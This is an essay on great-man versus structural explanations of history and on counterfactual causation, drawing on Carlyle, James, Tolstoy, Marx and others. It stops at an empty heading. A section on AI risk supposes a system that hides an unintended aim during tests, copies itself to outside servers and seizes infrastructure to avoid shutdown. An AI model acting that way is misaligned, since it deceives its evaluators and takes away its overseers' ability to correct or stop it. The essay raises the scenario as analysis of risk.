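# Great-man and structural explanations of history, and their use in reasoning about AI risk

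## What it means to say that one person changed history

Since at least the nineteenth century, historians and philosophers have disputed how much exceptional individuals direct the course of events. One side, which draws on the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle's 1840 lectures, gives *great-man explanations*. These attribute an outcome to one person's qualities or choices and imply that a different person would have brought about a different outcome. The other side, for which Leo Tolstoy argued in *War and Peace*, gives *structural explanations*. These attribute an outcome to conditions such as institutions, economic interests, technology or rivalry, which would have produced it whoever held the key positions. Many scholars take a position in between and hold that individuals matter only under certain conditions. The term "great man" does not imply praise, and it can refer to a woman or a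 tyrant.

The dispute between great-man and structural explanations is hard to settle when stated so broadly. Both sides accept that generals give orders and need armies. They disagree about what would have happened with somebody else in charge. Evidence can help answer the narrower question of how different the outcome would have been if a particular person had been absent and the likely replacement had acted instead.

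### The person and the replacement

Saying that one person changed history implies a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Since the American philosopher David Lewis took up such claims in the 1970s, philosophers have built theories of causation on them and worked out rules for judging them. Lewis held that the difference a cause makes is "a difference from what would have happened without it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001).

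Lewis asked his readers to imagine history with the cause completely removed and nothing like it left in its place. This works for a spark but not for a head of state, because a deputy, an heir or a rival soon fills the empty office. The contrastive account of causation, which the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer and others defend, fits rulers better. On this account, a full causal claim has four parts: this cause, rather than that alternative, brought about this effect, rather than that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. Likewise, whether a claim about a ruler is true can depend on whom one imagines in the ruler's place.

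*Replaceability* is the degree to which an actor's replacement, whether a person or a system, would have done the same. It is a matter of degree partly because nobody knows for certain who the replacement would have been. Suppose a king orders an invasion, and without him one of two heirs would have reigned. The first heir, who had a 70% chance of taking the throne, would also have invaded, but the second would not. The king's presence therefore raised the probability of an invasion from 70% to 100%, a smaller difference than a biographer might claim.

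A person can also be fully the cause of an event and still be replaceable. In a standard philosophical example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, who sees her pull the trigger, holds his fire. She killed the dictator, but the dictator would have died that day without her, so any judgment about whether she changed the country's future has to take the second assassin into account.

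### Spark and fuel

A spark that sets fire to a dry forest illustrates most of the remaining distinctions. The spark represents the individual, and the dry wood represents the conditions. The forest would not have burned if either had been missing, so both pass what lawyers call the but-for test, and both are causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a similar case in which a forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. The lightning and the match are both causes under all three formal definitions that he compares.

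Nobody can say what percentage of the fire was due to the spark and what percentage to the fuel, if the shares have to add up to a hundred. Halpern has proposed a measure of responsibility, which *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies to the forest fire. A cause's score is roughly 1 divided by the number of factors that must be changed or held fixed to prevent the fire. If the match or the lightning alone would have burned the forest, both must be removed, so each scores 1/2. If the fire needed both, removing either is enough, so each scores 1. Arguments over whether a leader or the circumstances "mattered more" often assume a fixed total to divide between them, but there is no such total when the outcome needed both.

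People still tend to name a single cause. Asked why the forest burned, they mention the match and not the oxygen in the air. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, argue that people pick out whatever departed from what they consider normal. They cite an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about a professor and an administrative assistant who each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she has to write down an important message. The department allowed assistants to take pens but told professors to buy their own. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant, although the problem arose only because both took pens.

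People who agree on every counterfactual can still disagree about "the" cause. This probably explains some of the dispute over great men. When an ambitious leader acts in a crisis, historians will name as the cause whichever of the two they do not take for granted. Asking what the leader's likely replacement would have done avoids this problem, because the answer does not depend on whether the leader or the crisis seems more remarkable.

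### Whether, when and in what form

An individual may change whether an event happens, when it happens, or what form it takes. Lewis built the same distinction into his later theory, in which one event influences another if changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, December rain affects when a forest fire happens but not whether it happens, delaying it from January to February. Bennett held that common sense counts the rain as a cause of the delay but not of the fire. On this view, a statesman who only delays a war by a year is a cause of the delay but not of the war.

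What one person changed depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. If a camper's spark sets fire to a forest on a Tuesday in August, after months of drought and with lightning storms every few days, the forest would almost certainly have burned that summer without the camper, but not on that Tuesday. The fire might not have reached the village either, because lightning on the far ridge might have burned different ground. The structural explanation, drought and frequent lightning, is compatible with the individual one because it explains why the forest burned that summer, while the camper's spark explains why it burned on Tuesday and why the fire reached the village.

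Halpern makes the point formally with an example in which either a match or lightning would have been enough to start a fire. His revised definition counts the two together as a cause, but neither by itself. He then adds variables that record how the fire came about, or how intense it was, since two sources may make a fiercer fire than one. In this richer model, the match and the lightning are each a cause. Halpern regards this as a merit of the definition, because someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it.

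If events are described too finely, the great-man explanation becomes trivially true. No two people would have fought the same war in every detail, so every commander would count as having changed history. Lewis did not distinguish all events this way. If he had, a victim's dinner would count as a cause of death by poison, because a full stomach makes the poison act more slowly. *Causes and Explanations*, a forerunner of Halpern's paper, requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts, which rules out "lighting a match and sneezing" as the cause of a fire. Biographies contain many similarly irrelevant details. The features worth testing are those people have reason to care about, such as the number of dead. For these, how an event unfolds can matter more than when or even whether it happens, as when a fire stops at the road instead of burning the town.

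### Necessary, sufficient, or only more likely

The spark was *necessary* if there would have been no fire without it, and *sufficient* if, with everything else as it was, a spark was enough to start one. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines a probability for each. The probability of necessity is the chance that the fire would not have occurred without the spark, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a spark would have produced a fire, given that neither occurred.

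An invented example shows how necessity and sufficiency can differ. Suppose a forest is dry on nine days in ten, sparks fall on one day in a hundred regardless of the weather, and a fire needs both. If a fire has occurred, the spark and the dryness were each certainly necessary. On a day with no spark and no fire, a spark would have started a fire if the wood was dry, so the spark's probability of sufficiency is 90%. On a wet day with no fire, dry wood would have led to a fire only if a spark fell, so the probability of sufficiency for dryness is 1%. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, uses this kind of reasoning about matches and oxygen to separate causes from what he calls enablers.

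The result depends on which factor is rare. In a damp country full of careless campers, the figures reverse, and drought is nearly enough by itself to cause a fire. Similarly, in politics, if explosive conditions are common and people able to exploit them are rare, the individual will look like the sufficient cause, but if such people are always available, the crisis will look sufficient instead.

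Often we can defend only the weaker claim that a person *raised the probability* of an outcome. Lewis allowed for this in his account of probabilistic causation, in which one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. Suppose that a leader raised the chance of war from 20% to 60%, and war came. We cannot be certain that there would have been peace without the leader. In a hundred such situations, we would expect sixty wars with the leader and twenty without. If such leaders never avert a war that would otherwise have come, forty of the sixty wars depended on the leader, so the probability of necessity is two thirds. If they sometimes avert one, the probability is higher.

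### Chance without character

*Contingency* is the degree to which an outcome would have changed if small earlier events had gone differently. An outcome can be highly contingent without having been decided by the person in charge, though writers on history easily infer that it was. Suppose a forest fire stopped short of a town because the wind dropped at four o'clock. The outcome was highly contingent, because the town would have burned if the wind had lasted a little longer. But it did not depend on anyone's character, since the town would have survived under any fire chief. Small accidents can decide battles too, such as fog lifting an hour early or a messenger taking the wrong road.

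One person can also make the difference to an event that was not very contingent. For example, a prince set on conquest may inherit the throne under a settled law of succession, so that no small mishap would have kept him from power or changed his mind. The war he starts is not very contingent, but he still made the difference if his brother would have kept the peace. In practice, an accident often determines who holds an office, and that person's choices then determine what happens next.

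How much the holder of a position can decide depends on *discretion*, the range of choices the position leaves open. If the law requires a forest warden to light a controlled burn on the first of March, it hardly matters who the warden is. It can matter more if the warden may choose the day and place, or decide not to burn at all. Even then, two wardens with the same training and worries might well choose the same day. A person has low replaceability only if they have discretion and their likely replacement would have used it differently.

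### Two kinds of AI catastrophe

Writers on AI risk divide over future events in a similar way. *Single-system risk* is the risk that one AI system, or copies of it, will cause a catastrophe while pursuing aims its makers did not intend. For example, a company might train a system to run its research and give it wide access to computers, but the system acquires an unintended aim during training. It hides this aim during tests, copies itself to outside servers and gains control of enough infrastructure that nobody can shut it down. A system with the intended aims would have done none of this in the same position.

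*Systemic risk*, which many authors call structural risk, is the risk that the interaction of many AI systems, firms and states will produce a catastrophe that no one actor intends or controls. For example, rival states might hand more and more of their early-warning and targeting decisions to AI systems because each sees the others responding faster. A false alarm could then trigger a response, the other side's systems could react within seconds, and a war could begin before any minister had read a report, even though every system worked as designed. If one firm had supplied a different system, the states would still have been under the same pressure to respond quickly.

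Governments, funders and researchers have limited money and time, so they have some reason to rank the risk from an AI system with the wrong aims against the risk from an arms race. Work on the aims of individual systems does little about an arms race, and a treaty that slows the race may do little about a deceptive system. No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened yet, so there are no cases to count, but history has a long record on what looks like a related question, whether the worst disasters depended on particular rulers. If they did, that might be a reason to worry most about a single powerful system with the wrong aims. If much the same disasters would have happened under almost anyone, rivalry and incentives might deserve more of the attention. This inference assumes that an AI system would influence future events in roughly the way a ruler influenced past ones, and that the causes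 of past disasters are a guide to the causes of a kind that has never occurred.

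## The case that exceptional individuals direct history

Most discussions of the great-man position begin with six lectures that Thomas Carlyle gave in London in May 1840 and published the next year as *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*. Each lecture covered one type of hero. The first was about the hero as a god, with Odin as the example, because Carlyle believed the Norse had come to worship a real man. The later lectures covered the prophet (Muhammad), the poet (Dante and Shakespeare), the priest (Luther and John Knox), the man of letters (Samuel Johnson, Rousseau and Robert Burns) and finally the king (Cromwell and Napoleon).

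Carlyle included poets and preachers on the list because he thought people change the world mainly through their ideas. He held that everything human beings have built or established is the outward form of thoughts that great men had first. In his account of Norse religion, many people feel a vague wonder at the world, and the first real thinker among them finds words for it. His listeners recognise what he tells them because they were close to thinking it themselves. Carlyle compared the thought in their minds to writing in invisible ink, which the thinker's words make visible. Later generations of thinkers add to this system of thought until nobody can say who contributed what.

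This account creates a difficulty for Carlyle, because if everyone was close to having the thought, someone else might have had it a few years later. Critics of his day made a similar point about Luther, whom they called a "creature of the Time". Carlyle replied that some ages have badly needed a great man, failed to find one, and gone to ruin. He compared an age of doubt and distress to dry fuel, and the great man to the lightning "without which the fuel never would have burnt".

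Carlyle therefore thought that conditions had some influence. The American philosopher Sidney Hook noted a century later that people often take Carlyle to deny this, when he claimed only that great men were the decisive factor. Carlyle's argument assumes that times ripe for change are common and great men are rare, but he offered little evidence for this, and in making it he named no age that had called for a great man in vain. In his last lecture, he even wrote that a revolution must end in "some Cromwell or Napoleon", which suggests that revolutionary France would have found a strong ruler of some kind without Bonaparte.

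### Whether heroes deserve obedience

Carlyle also made a moral claim, and readers who dislike it can easily reject his view of history for that reason. He thought that admiration for a superior is the noblest human feeling and that society rests on it. He compared ranks and titles to banknotes backed by the gold of real greatness, and said that too many forged notes bring on a revolution. Discussing a Tibetan belief that priests can find the greatest man of each generation, he wrote that such a man, once found, ought to receive "an obedience which knows no bounds". According to the University of Iowa's notes on Carlyle, he insisted more and more on the disorder he expected from democracy in his later pamphlets, from *Chartism* in 1840 to "Shooting Niagara" in 1867.

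Carlyle's political conclusion does not follow from the claim that exceptional individuals direct history, since those individuals include tyrants as well as wise lawgivers. One could even draw the opposite conclusion. If a single ruler can do so much, and may turn out to be wicked or foolish, people have good reason to limit any ruler's power. Carlyle admitted that nobody had a good method of finding the greatest man. He thought the Tibetan priests' methods were hardly worse than the European custom of taking the eldest son of a certain family. Without a reliable method, people will often give unlimited obedience to the wrong person.

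### James's argument from Darwin

Forty years later, the American philosopher and psychologist William James defended the causal claim more carefully in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880). He was answering the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had argued that society must make the great man before he can remake it. James attributed the great differences between Elizabeth's England and Queen Anne's to the accumulated influence of individuals' examples, initiatives and decisions. He said that Spencer and his followers credited geography, ancestry and circumstances instead.

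James began with what makes an explanation useful. If a boy throws a stone and kills a sparrow, anyone who wants to know why the sparrow died should look to the boy, even though in a sense the whole history of the universe led up to that throw, and the boy might not have been standing there if the Milky Way had been different. James granted, for the sake of argument, that everything is predetermined, but denied that this makes every earlier condition worth mentioning. Some sets of causes operate almost independently of one another. The mould on a biscuit in a warship's storeroom grows the same way whatever happens in a battle, and a captain who took it into account while fighting would probably lose.

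James then turned to Darwin, who had separated the question of what produces variations from the question of what preserves them. Causes inside the body, which Darwin did not try to explain, produce variations among the young, and the surroundings then preserve some of the young and destroy others. Earlier theorists of evolution thought that tall trees both preserved long-necked giraffes and produced them, by making the animals stretch. On Darwin's account, tall trees explain why long necks lasted, but not why a particular calf had one. James argued that the same is true of people. The same parents, living in the same conditions, can have a genius and then a dunce, so the conditions cannot explain the difference.

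On this view, society selects which individuals gain influence. "Not every 'man' fits every 'hour,'" James wrote. In his examples, John Stuart Mill would have died unknown in the tenth century, nineteenth-century doctors would have put Peter the Hermit, who preached the First Crusade, in an asylum, and Cromwell and Napoleon needed their revolutions. James added that earlier individuals usually set these limits, because each great man changes a society in ways that leave less room for people of another kind. After Voltaire, for example, someone like Peter the Hermit would have had no influence in France.

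The person society selects then changes society, and the argument depends most on this step. James compared the change to fermentation. A jar of milk can become a sour clot or koumiss, a mildly alcoholic drink, depending on which ferment takes hold first. A nation may have several ways to prosper, and the people who happen to be there determine which one it takes. Once it has taken one, the others close. James likened this to a young man who has to choose between business and the ministry by a certain day. After some years working in a counting-house, he finds the clergyman he might have been less real than a dream.

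James claimed more for individuals in some of his historical examples than in others. Robert Clive, whose victories helped to found British rule in India, tried to shoot himself at Madras as a young man, and James doubted that England would have had its imperial ideal if Clive had died. James was more cautious about Germany and Italy. He thought an observer could have predicted long in advance that both would unite if somebody managed to start the process. But he thought nobody could have predicted that one strong state in each country would absorb the others rather than join them in a federation, because that depended on the accident that Bismarck, Cavour and Napoleon III held power at the same time. Here James claimed only that individuals decided what form unification took. Elsewhere in the lecture, he supposed that without Bismarck the Germans would have gone on seeing themselves as a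 nation of unpolitical scholars. The two remarks are consistent only if nobody else in Prussia could have started unification, which James did not show.

### Why having causes does not make a person replaceable

James answered Spencer's main argument by supposing that social pressures somehow did produce William Shakespeare at Stratford in April 1564. He then asked whether, if Shakespeare had died in infancy, another mother in Stratford would have had to give birth to a duplicate to restore the balance. Hardly anyone would say yes, however firmly they believe that everything has a cause.

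Spencer had shown, at most, that great men have causes, which doesn't mean that others could have taken their place. Some things that have causes are replaceable. If one drop of water hadn't leaked into a boat, the same pressure would have pushed in another. But an army may train a thousand officers who could each command a particular fort, and one who also has a gift for strategy that none of the others share. The army and the wider society produced all of them, yet the strategist would be much harder to replace than a fort commander. Even if Spencer could have traced every one of Bismarck's qualities to Prussian history, he would still have needed to show that, without Bismarck, somebody else would have done much the same.

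The argument does not establish that any particular person was irreplaceable. That depends on how rare the necessary qualities were and how much they affected the outcome. Darwin's theory allows for either answer. If many giraffe calves in every generation have slightly longer necks, the trees determine how the species develops, and no single calf matters. James thought that surroundings usually allow a wider range of outcomes than this. He pointed out that Borneo and New Guinea have similar climates and forests but very different animals. The example shows that similar surroundings are compatible with different outcomes, but it does not show that exceptional individuals explain the difference, because the two islands received their animals from different continents.

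Grant Allen, a follower of Spencer, replied that great men differ only slightly from the people around them. He argued that the differences between Greek minds were tiny compared with the difference between any Greek and any Egyptian. James, in *The Importance Of Individuals* (1890), was willing to accept this, but he denied that the size of a difference determines its importance. An inch is a small length, but an extra inch on the end of a nose is very noticeable. Similarly, a slight difference in temperament between two people can have large effects if one of them commands an army.

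James conceded in this essay that some organising genius was bound to emerge from the French Revolution. He insisted only that the genius's having Bonaparte's peculiarities, rather than another man's, made a difference. This is close to what Carlyle wrote about "some Cromwell or Napoleon". It narrows the great-man claim but doesn't make it trivial, because two strong rulers might both restore order in France and still differ over whether to stop at its borders or march to Moscow.

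### Modern versions

The position still has defenders. The British military historian John Keegan remarked that anyone who read the lives of Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao, Roosevelt and Churchill would find the twentieth century's political history in them. This is a stronger claim than James made in 1890 if it means that other leaders would have given the century a different political history, but a much weaker one if it means only that these six took part in most of the important decisions.

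The Common Reader's *In defence of the Great Man Theory of history* extends the claim to art and science. It argues that great talent is irreplaceable, though great men are not the only people who make history. It reasons that the Renaissance gave talent everything a culture can offer yet produced few people of the highest accomplishment, so something besides the culture must have made the difference. James had used the same reasoning against Allen, who credited Greek thought to Greek geography and trade. James asked why, if those were enough, the Phoenicians did not surpass the Greeks.

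Both examples are good evidence that favourable conditions are not sufficient, but weaker evidence that nobody could have replaced the people who succeeded. A city that produced only three great painters in a century might have had a fourth person who could have become one, but never got the commissions because they went to the other three.

### Choosing heroes after the outcome

Critics object that believers in great men decide who was great only after they know the outcome. Suppose a thousand generals each fight five battles, with even odds in every battle regardless of ability. About thirty-one would win all five. Their biographers would find boldness and foresight in each, and few people would read about the equally bold generals who lost their first battle. A list of victorious commanders is therefore weak evidence about whether exceptional ability wins wars.

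Carlyle's Odin is an extreme case. He admitted that there is no historical record of Odin as a man, but inferred from the Norse religion that Odin had existed, assuming that somebody must have been the first to think what the Norse believed. Anyone who reasons this way will conclude that every lasting institution had a great founder.

James's partial reply was that the other side does the same thing. He predicted that Allen would always show, after the fact, that a nation's character suited its surroundings, but never that no other character would have suited them. The criticism was fair, but it also applied to James. He borrowed a comparison between Sardinia, which had every material advantage, and Sicily, which had a far more brilliant history, from a writer who blamed foreign rule for Sardinia's stagnation. James asked why the Sardinians had never won their independence, and answered that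 the island had produced nobody with enough patriotism and ability to rouse the others. His only evidence was that independence never came. In the same passage he wrote that great men appear everywhere from time to time, which makes their absence from Sardinia over some thirty centuries harder to believe.

A better reply is that a claim about a particular case can be true even if historians chose the case in hindsight. Whether Germany would have developed differently without Bismarck does not depend on why historians became interested in him. However, a few famous cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence of how often individuals matter. To support a general claim, researchers have to choose people without regard to results, for example by including every monarch who reigned in a given period.

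Believers in great men could also commit to predictions in advance. James thought a student of society could predict, at most, that people will follow if "a genius of a certain sort" shows the way. This is hard to test because the usual evidence that someone was the right sort of genius is that people followed. A fairer test would be to describe the qualities of such a genius first, find everyone who had them, including those who failed, and compare what happened around them with what happened elsewhere.

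### Prominence and influence

Another objection is that the position rests on confusing prominence with influence. A ruler's name appears on every decree, whoever drafted it. Perlego's study guide to the great man theory, which draws on work by the classicist Sarah Ferrario, reports that Greek writers of the fifth century BC credited the victory at Troy to Agamemnon, who led the army, and not to Epeius, who built the wooden horse. Keegan's remark is open to the same doubt. A biography of Stalin would cover much of Soviet political history even if any of his rivals would have made the same decisions in his place.

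Carlyle's portrait of Voltaire unintentionally supports the objection. When Voltaire came to Paris at eighty-four, crowds surrounded his carriage and ladies plucked hairs from his fur as relics. Carlyle explained that the French adored mockery and that Voltaire was the greatest mocker among them, "of all Frenchmen the most French". If that is right, Voltaire owed some of his fame to being what his public already admired, so his fame is poor evidence that he changed them.

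Prominence is sometimes itself a source of influence. Soldiers may march for a general they revere when they would desert anyone else. A rival with the same plan but without the reputation could not replace that general, at least not quickly.

The causal claim also doesn't require that the individuals be famous. James included "the Joneses and the Smiths" among the causes of social change, alongside Grant and Bismarck, and Clive was an obscure clerk when he tried to shoot himself. If Troy fell because of the horse, and nobody else in the Greek camp could have built it, then Epeius was the great man and the Greek writers credited the wrong person. But this defence makes Carlyle's theory less useful as a guide to whom historians should study. If the person who made the difference may have been a carpenter or a clerk, historians cannot rely on fame to find that person.

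## The case that structures decide and individuals are replaceable

The structural case includes at least four arguments: that no single will can move millions of people, that society produces its great men and everything they work with, that conditions create a role that someone will fill, and that rulers and battles are only surface effects of slow changes in geography and economic life. These arguments are independent, so one can fail without undermining the others.

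### Tolstoy and the sum of small wills

In *War and Peace*, Tolstoy tried to explain why a vast army marched into Russia in 1812. Historians of his day blamed Napoleon's ambition, the Tsar's firmness, a wrong done to the Duke of Oldenburg and the mistakes of diplomats. Tolstoy thought these causes far too small to account for the slaughter. He pointed out that the war also needed French corporals willing to serve a second term. If a thousand corporals had refused, and the privates with them, Napoleon could not have fought.

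In the second epilogue of *War and Peace*, Tolstoy argued that people see an order followed by an event and conclude that the order caused it, because they forget all the orders that nobody carried out. Napoleon spent years preparing to invade England and never attempted it, yet he invaded Russia, a country he said he wanted as an ally. Tolstoy concluded that people carry out an order only when it fits the way events are already going. He compared this to men hauling a log, each with an opinion about where to take it. Wherever the log ends up, one of them will have recommended something like it, and Tolstoy thought that giving an order amounted to no more than this.

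Tolstoy was right that a historian who remembers only the orders that succeeded will overrate rulers. But his example of Napoleon's abandoned invasion of England shows only that orders fail against a large enough obstacle, in this case the Royal Navy. It does not show that the French army would have entered Russia without an order.

If the cause of an event lies in everyone's will, historians need a way to add the wills together, and Tolstoy took calculus as his model. A mathematician can find how far a cart travels at a changing speed by dividing the journey into very short moments, multiplying the speed in each moment by the moment's length, and adding the results. The total approaches the exact distance as the moments shrink towards zero. In history, the small quantities are individual people's inclinations, and the historian has to find their sum. Tolstoy thought that historians who study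 kings and commanders wrongly treat one person's will as equal to that sum.

On this model, a commander is one term among a million, and removing him should hardly change the total. That is true only if the terms are independent of one another. Suppose that each of a hundred thousand soldiers will march if he expects the others to march, and will otherwise stay in camp. The army could then either invade or stay put, and an order from someone they all expect the others to obey decides which. The commander's will now affects the total through every soldier. Similarly, thousands of corporals would have had to refuse to serve before the war became impossible, but Tolstoy conceded that there would also have been no war if Napoleon had not ordered his troops to advance.

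Isaiah Berlin's 1953 essay *The Hedgehog and the Fox* argued that Tolstoy had a gift for seeing particular people and moments but longed for a single law that would explain them all. Berlin found Tolstoy's attacks on other people's theories much more convincing than the theory he offered himself. Nobody has worked out how to measure or add up the inclinations of millions of people, and Tolstoy admitted that no one could say how far historians might get. Berlin also noticed that Tolstoy changed the Russian commander, Kutuzov, to suit the theory. In early drafts Kutuzov is a sly old courtier, but in the finished novel he has the simple wisdom to let events take their course. If that wisdom helped to save Russia, it mattered who commanded the Russian army.

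### What society supplies

Spencer, the philosopher whom James attacked in 1880, argued that great men are either sent by God, which makes history a branch of theology, or have natural causes and are products of their society, just as its language, institutions and tools are. He concluded that explaining the changes a great man makes requires studying the conditions that produced him. James's reply, that having causes does not make a person replaceable, is a good answer to this part of the argument.

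Spencer also argued that great men can do nothing without what other people have accumulated. He asked readers to imagine James Watt in a tribe that had no iron, or the astronomer Laplace without the mathematics developed since ancient Egypt. Caesar needed disciplined troops, and the Prussian commander Moltke needed a nation of some forty million to provide his soldiers. Spencer compared admirers of great men to someone who marvels that a grain of detonating powder can sink a ship but never mentions the main charge, the shell or the cannon.

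This argument shows that exceptional people need the right conditions, which limit when things can happen. Nobody could have built Watt's engine before there were lathes, but the argument leaves open whether anyone else would have built it afterwards. A grain of powder seems unimportant because any other grain would do as well. Spencer needed to show that Watt and Moltke were as easy to replace, but the comparison assumes it. He also claimed that some races could never produce a Newton or a Beethoven. Later science discredited that claim, and the argument about accumulated knowledge does not depend on it.

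### The role and whoever fills it

Marxists argued for replaceability more directly. Karl Marx's *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) is about the coup of December 1851, in which Napoleon's nephew seized control of France. Marx wrote that people make their own history, but not in circumstances they choose. He attributed the coup to a class struggle that left no class able to rule, and to the support of millions of peasants with small plots, who were too scattered to organise for themselves. In a later preface, he complained that Victor Hugo had made Louis Bonaparte look great by blaming the whole coup on him, and said his own aim was to show how the class struggle had allowed a mediocre man to play the hero.

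Even so, in Marx's account the peasants supported Louis Bonaparte largely because he shared Napoleon's surname, and few other French politicians could have replaced him in that respect.

Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels turned the idea into a general rule in *Engels to Borgius*, a letter of January 1894. He wrote that it was an accident that Napoleon in particular became dictator of France, but that the Republic, exhausted by war, needed a military dictator, and another man would have filled the role if Napoleon had been missing. As proof, Engels claimed that "the man has always been found as soon as he became necessary", and gave Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell as examples.

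In his 1898 essay *On the Role of the Individual in History*, Plekhanov named possible substitutes for Napoleon, the usual example of an irreplaceable man. In 1799 the politician Sieyès was looking for "a good sword", a general who could restore order. His first choice was Joubert, whom Plekhanov confuses with another general, Jourdan. After Joubert died at the battle of Novi that August, people talked of replacing him with Moreau, MacDonald or Bernadotte, and only later with Napoleon, who took power in November.

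Plekhanov also had evidence that military talent was more common than it had seemed under the monarchy, when commoners could rarely rise to high command. In 1789, several future famous generals were sergeants or corporals. Augereau was a fencing master, Lannes a dyer and Bessières a barber. If the old order had survived, nobody would have suspected that they could command armies. Carlyle and James assumed that exceptional people are rare, but they could count only those who had been given a chance.

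### Whether a substitute always appears

Sidney Hook objected in 1943 that a substitute is not guaranteed, since a society may badly need a capable leader and not get one. Engels listed only cases in which somebody appeared, so his list could not include a state that collapsed because nobody came forward. Engels's rule also risks being circular. If the only sign that a ruler was necessary is that one turned up, no case could count against the rule.

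The best structural reply is Plekhanov's account of what he called an optical illusion. By becoming dictator, Napoleon stopped every other general from becoming dictator. The others never got to show their abilities, so his look unique, and people credit him with power that came from the society that supported him. The lack of an obvious rival is therefore poor evidence that a person was irreplaceable. This reply works better for rulers than for artists, because other candidates will seek a vacant dictatorship, whereas James was right that Stratford would not have produced a second Shakespeare to replace the first.

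Plekhanov's reply gives reason to expect a substitute when many trained people want the same position. It does not justify the word "always", and Engels wrote only that a substitute would be found "in the long run". Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone able to fill a role comes forward. Over twenty years the chance is about 88%, so a need that lasts a generation will probably be met, but a government that needs such a person within the year has only a 10% chance of getting one.

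Plekhanov accepted something close to this. He imagined a person who hears that an event is inevitable and goes to sleep until it happens. If the forecast depended on that person's work and nobody else does it, the event may come later than predicted, be less complete, or not happen at all.

A substitute might also behave differently, and Plekhanov's main example weakens his case here. He supposed that a general more peaceful than Napoleon had taken power and not turned all of Europe against himself. This general would have died in his palace in Paris, and the Bourbon kings would not have returned. People would eventually have tired of military rule, and the liberal Louis-Philippe might have become king in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. Plekhanov thought that the internal life of France would have differed little in the end, because he was mainly interested in which class would hold power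 there. But in this version of events Europe avoids most of the Napoleonic Wars, which killed millions of people, so his own example suggests that it mattered a great deal which general took power.

### Independent discovery

Science and invention provide the best evidence that individuals are replaceable, because several people have often reached the same result separately. In these cases the substitute actually existed. Engels used this argument when he noted that the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan had independently arrived at Marx's theory of history.

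In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both isolated oxygen. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary knowledge and enough able people, an invention becomes more or less inevitable.

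Calculus is the most famous case of independent discovery. Isaac Newton developed his version in the 1660s but published little about it for decades. Gottfried Leibniz developed his in the 1670s and published it in 1684. Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism, but historians now generally accept that they worked independently. If Newton had died in childhood, mathematicians would probably still have learned calculus from Leibniz at about the same time. Ogburn suspected that somebody else would have discovered it if neither man had lived.

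The two versions differed, though. Leibniz's notation was easier to use, and historians often blame Britain's loyalty to Newton's notation for the weakness of British mathematics in the following century. Even in this case, the individuals affected the form of the discovery in ways that had consequences.

More seriously, lists like Ogburn and Thomas's leave out discoveries made by only one person. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained the problem in 1963 by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 368 apples will have no hands on them, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, 61 will have three, and a few will have more. More than a third of the apples therefore stay on the tree, and another third would have stayed there if one particular person had been absent. Someone who listed only the apples that two or more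 people had grabbed would still have more than 260 cases, and might wrongly conclude that somebody was bound to pick every apple.

Price's comparison probably makes discoverers look less replaceable than they are. Unlike the blindfolded people in it, scientists can see what they are reaching for, and they can reach for the same apple again next year. The American sociologist Robert Merton argued that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if rival researchers had not stopped when they heard the news. Plekhanov had made a similar point, that when one talented person solves a problem, others turn their attention elsewhere. We can fairly conclude from the lists that many discoverers were replaceable, but not what proportion were.

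Applying this evidence to politics is also risky. Leibniz and Newton arrived at the same mathematics partly because their problems had correct answers. A general who takes over a government faces no such constraint, and two different generals may use the same army for opposite purposes. Delay also matters more in politics. A discovery made ten years late still brings most of its benefits, but a peacemaker who comes ten years late may arrive after the war has been fought.

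### Slow changes beneath events

Fernand Braudel was a leading member of the Annales school, a group of French historians named after the journal that Marc Bloch and Lucien Febvre founded in 1929. His history of the Mediterranean in the age of Philip II of Spain, published in 1949, has three parts. The first covers mountains, coasts, climate and sea routes, which hardly change over centuries. The second covers economies, states and civilisations, which change over generations. Braudel compared events to foam on the tides of history, and he left diplomacy and war to the third part and the king's death to its last pages.

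Half a century earlier, the French historian Gabriel Monod had used much the same image in a passage that Plekhanov quotes. Monod likened most famous events to waves that gleam for a moment and break on the shore, while the tide moves steadily underneath. Plekhanov agreed that historians should study economic conditions, but he thought the image misleading. He argued that slow economic change sooner or later requires a society to change its institutions, often quickly, and that people have to make those changes, so they do more than symbolise a process that would have gone on without them.

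Braudel's approach is most convincing about the limits that every ruler in the region faced. Winter storms kept fleets in harbour whoever was king, and no king of Spain could make a letter cross his empire faster than a ship or a horse could carry it. But these limits do not explain why Philip sent the Armada against England in 1588, since a more cautious king with the same coasts and winds might have kept it at home.

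The claim that individuals matter less over long periods also depends on their effects fading, so that societies tend to return to their earlier course. Engels compared events to a zigzag line that follows economic development more closely over longer periods. Suppose each ruler randomly pushes a country one step towards or away from prosperity. If every push soon fades, the country will stay near the course its economy sets. If the pushes are permanent, they accumulate, and after a hundred rulers the country will typically be about ten steps from that course. James believed that some choices close off the alternatives for good, which would make their effects permanent.

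### How much structural authors concede

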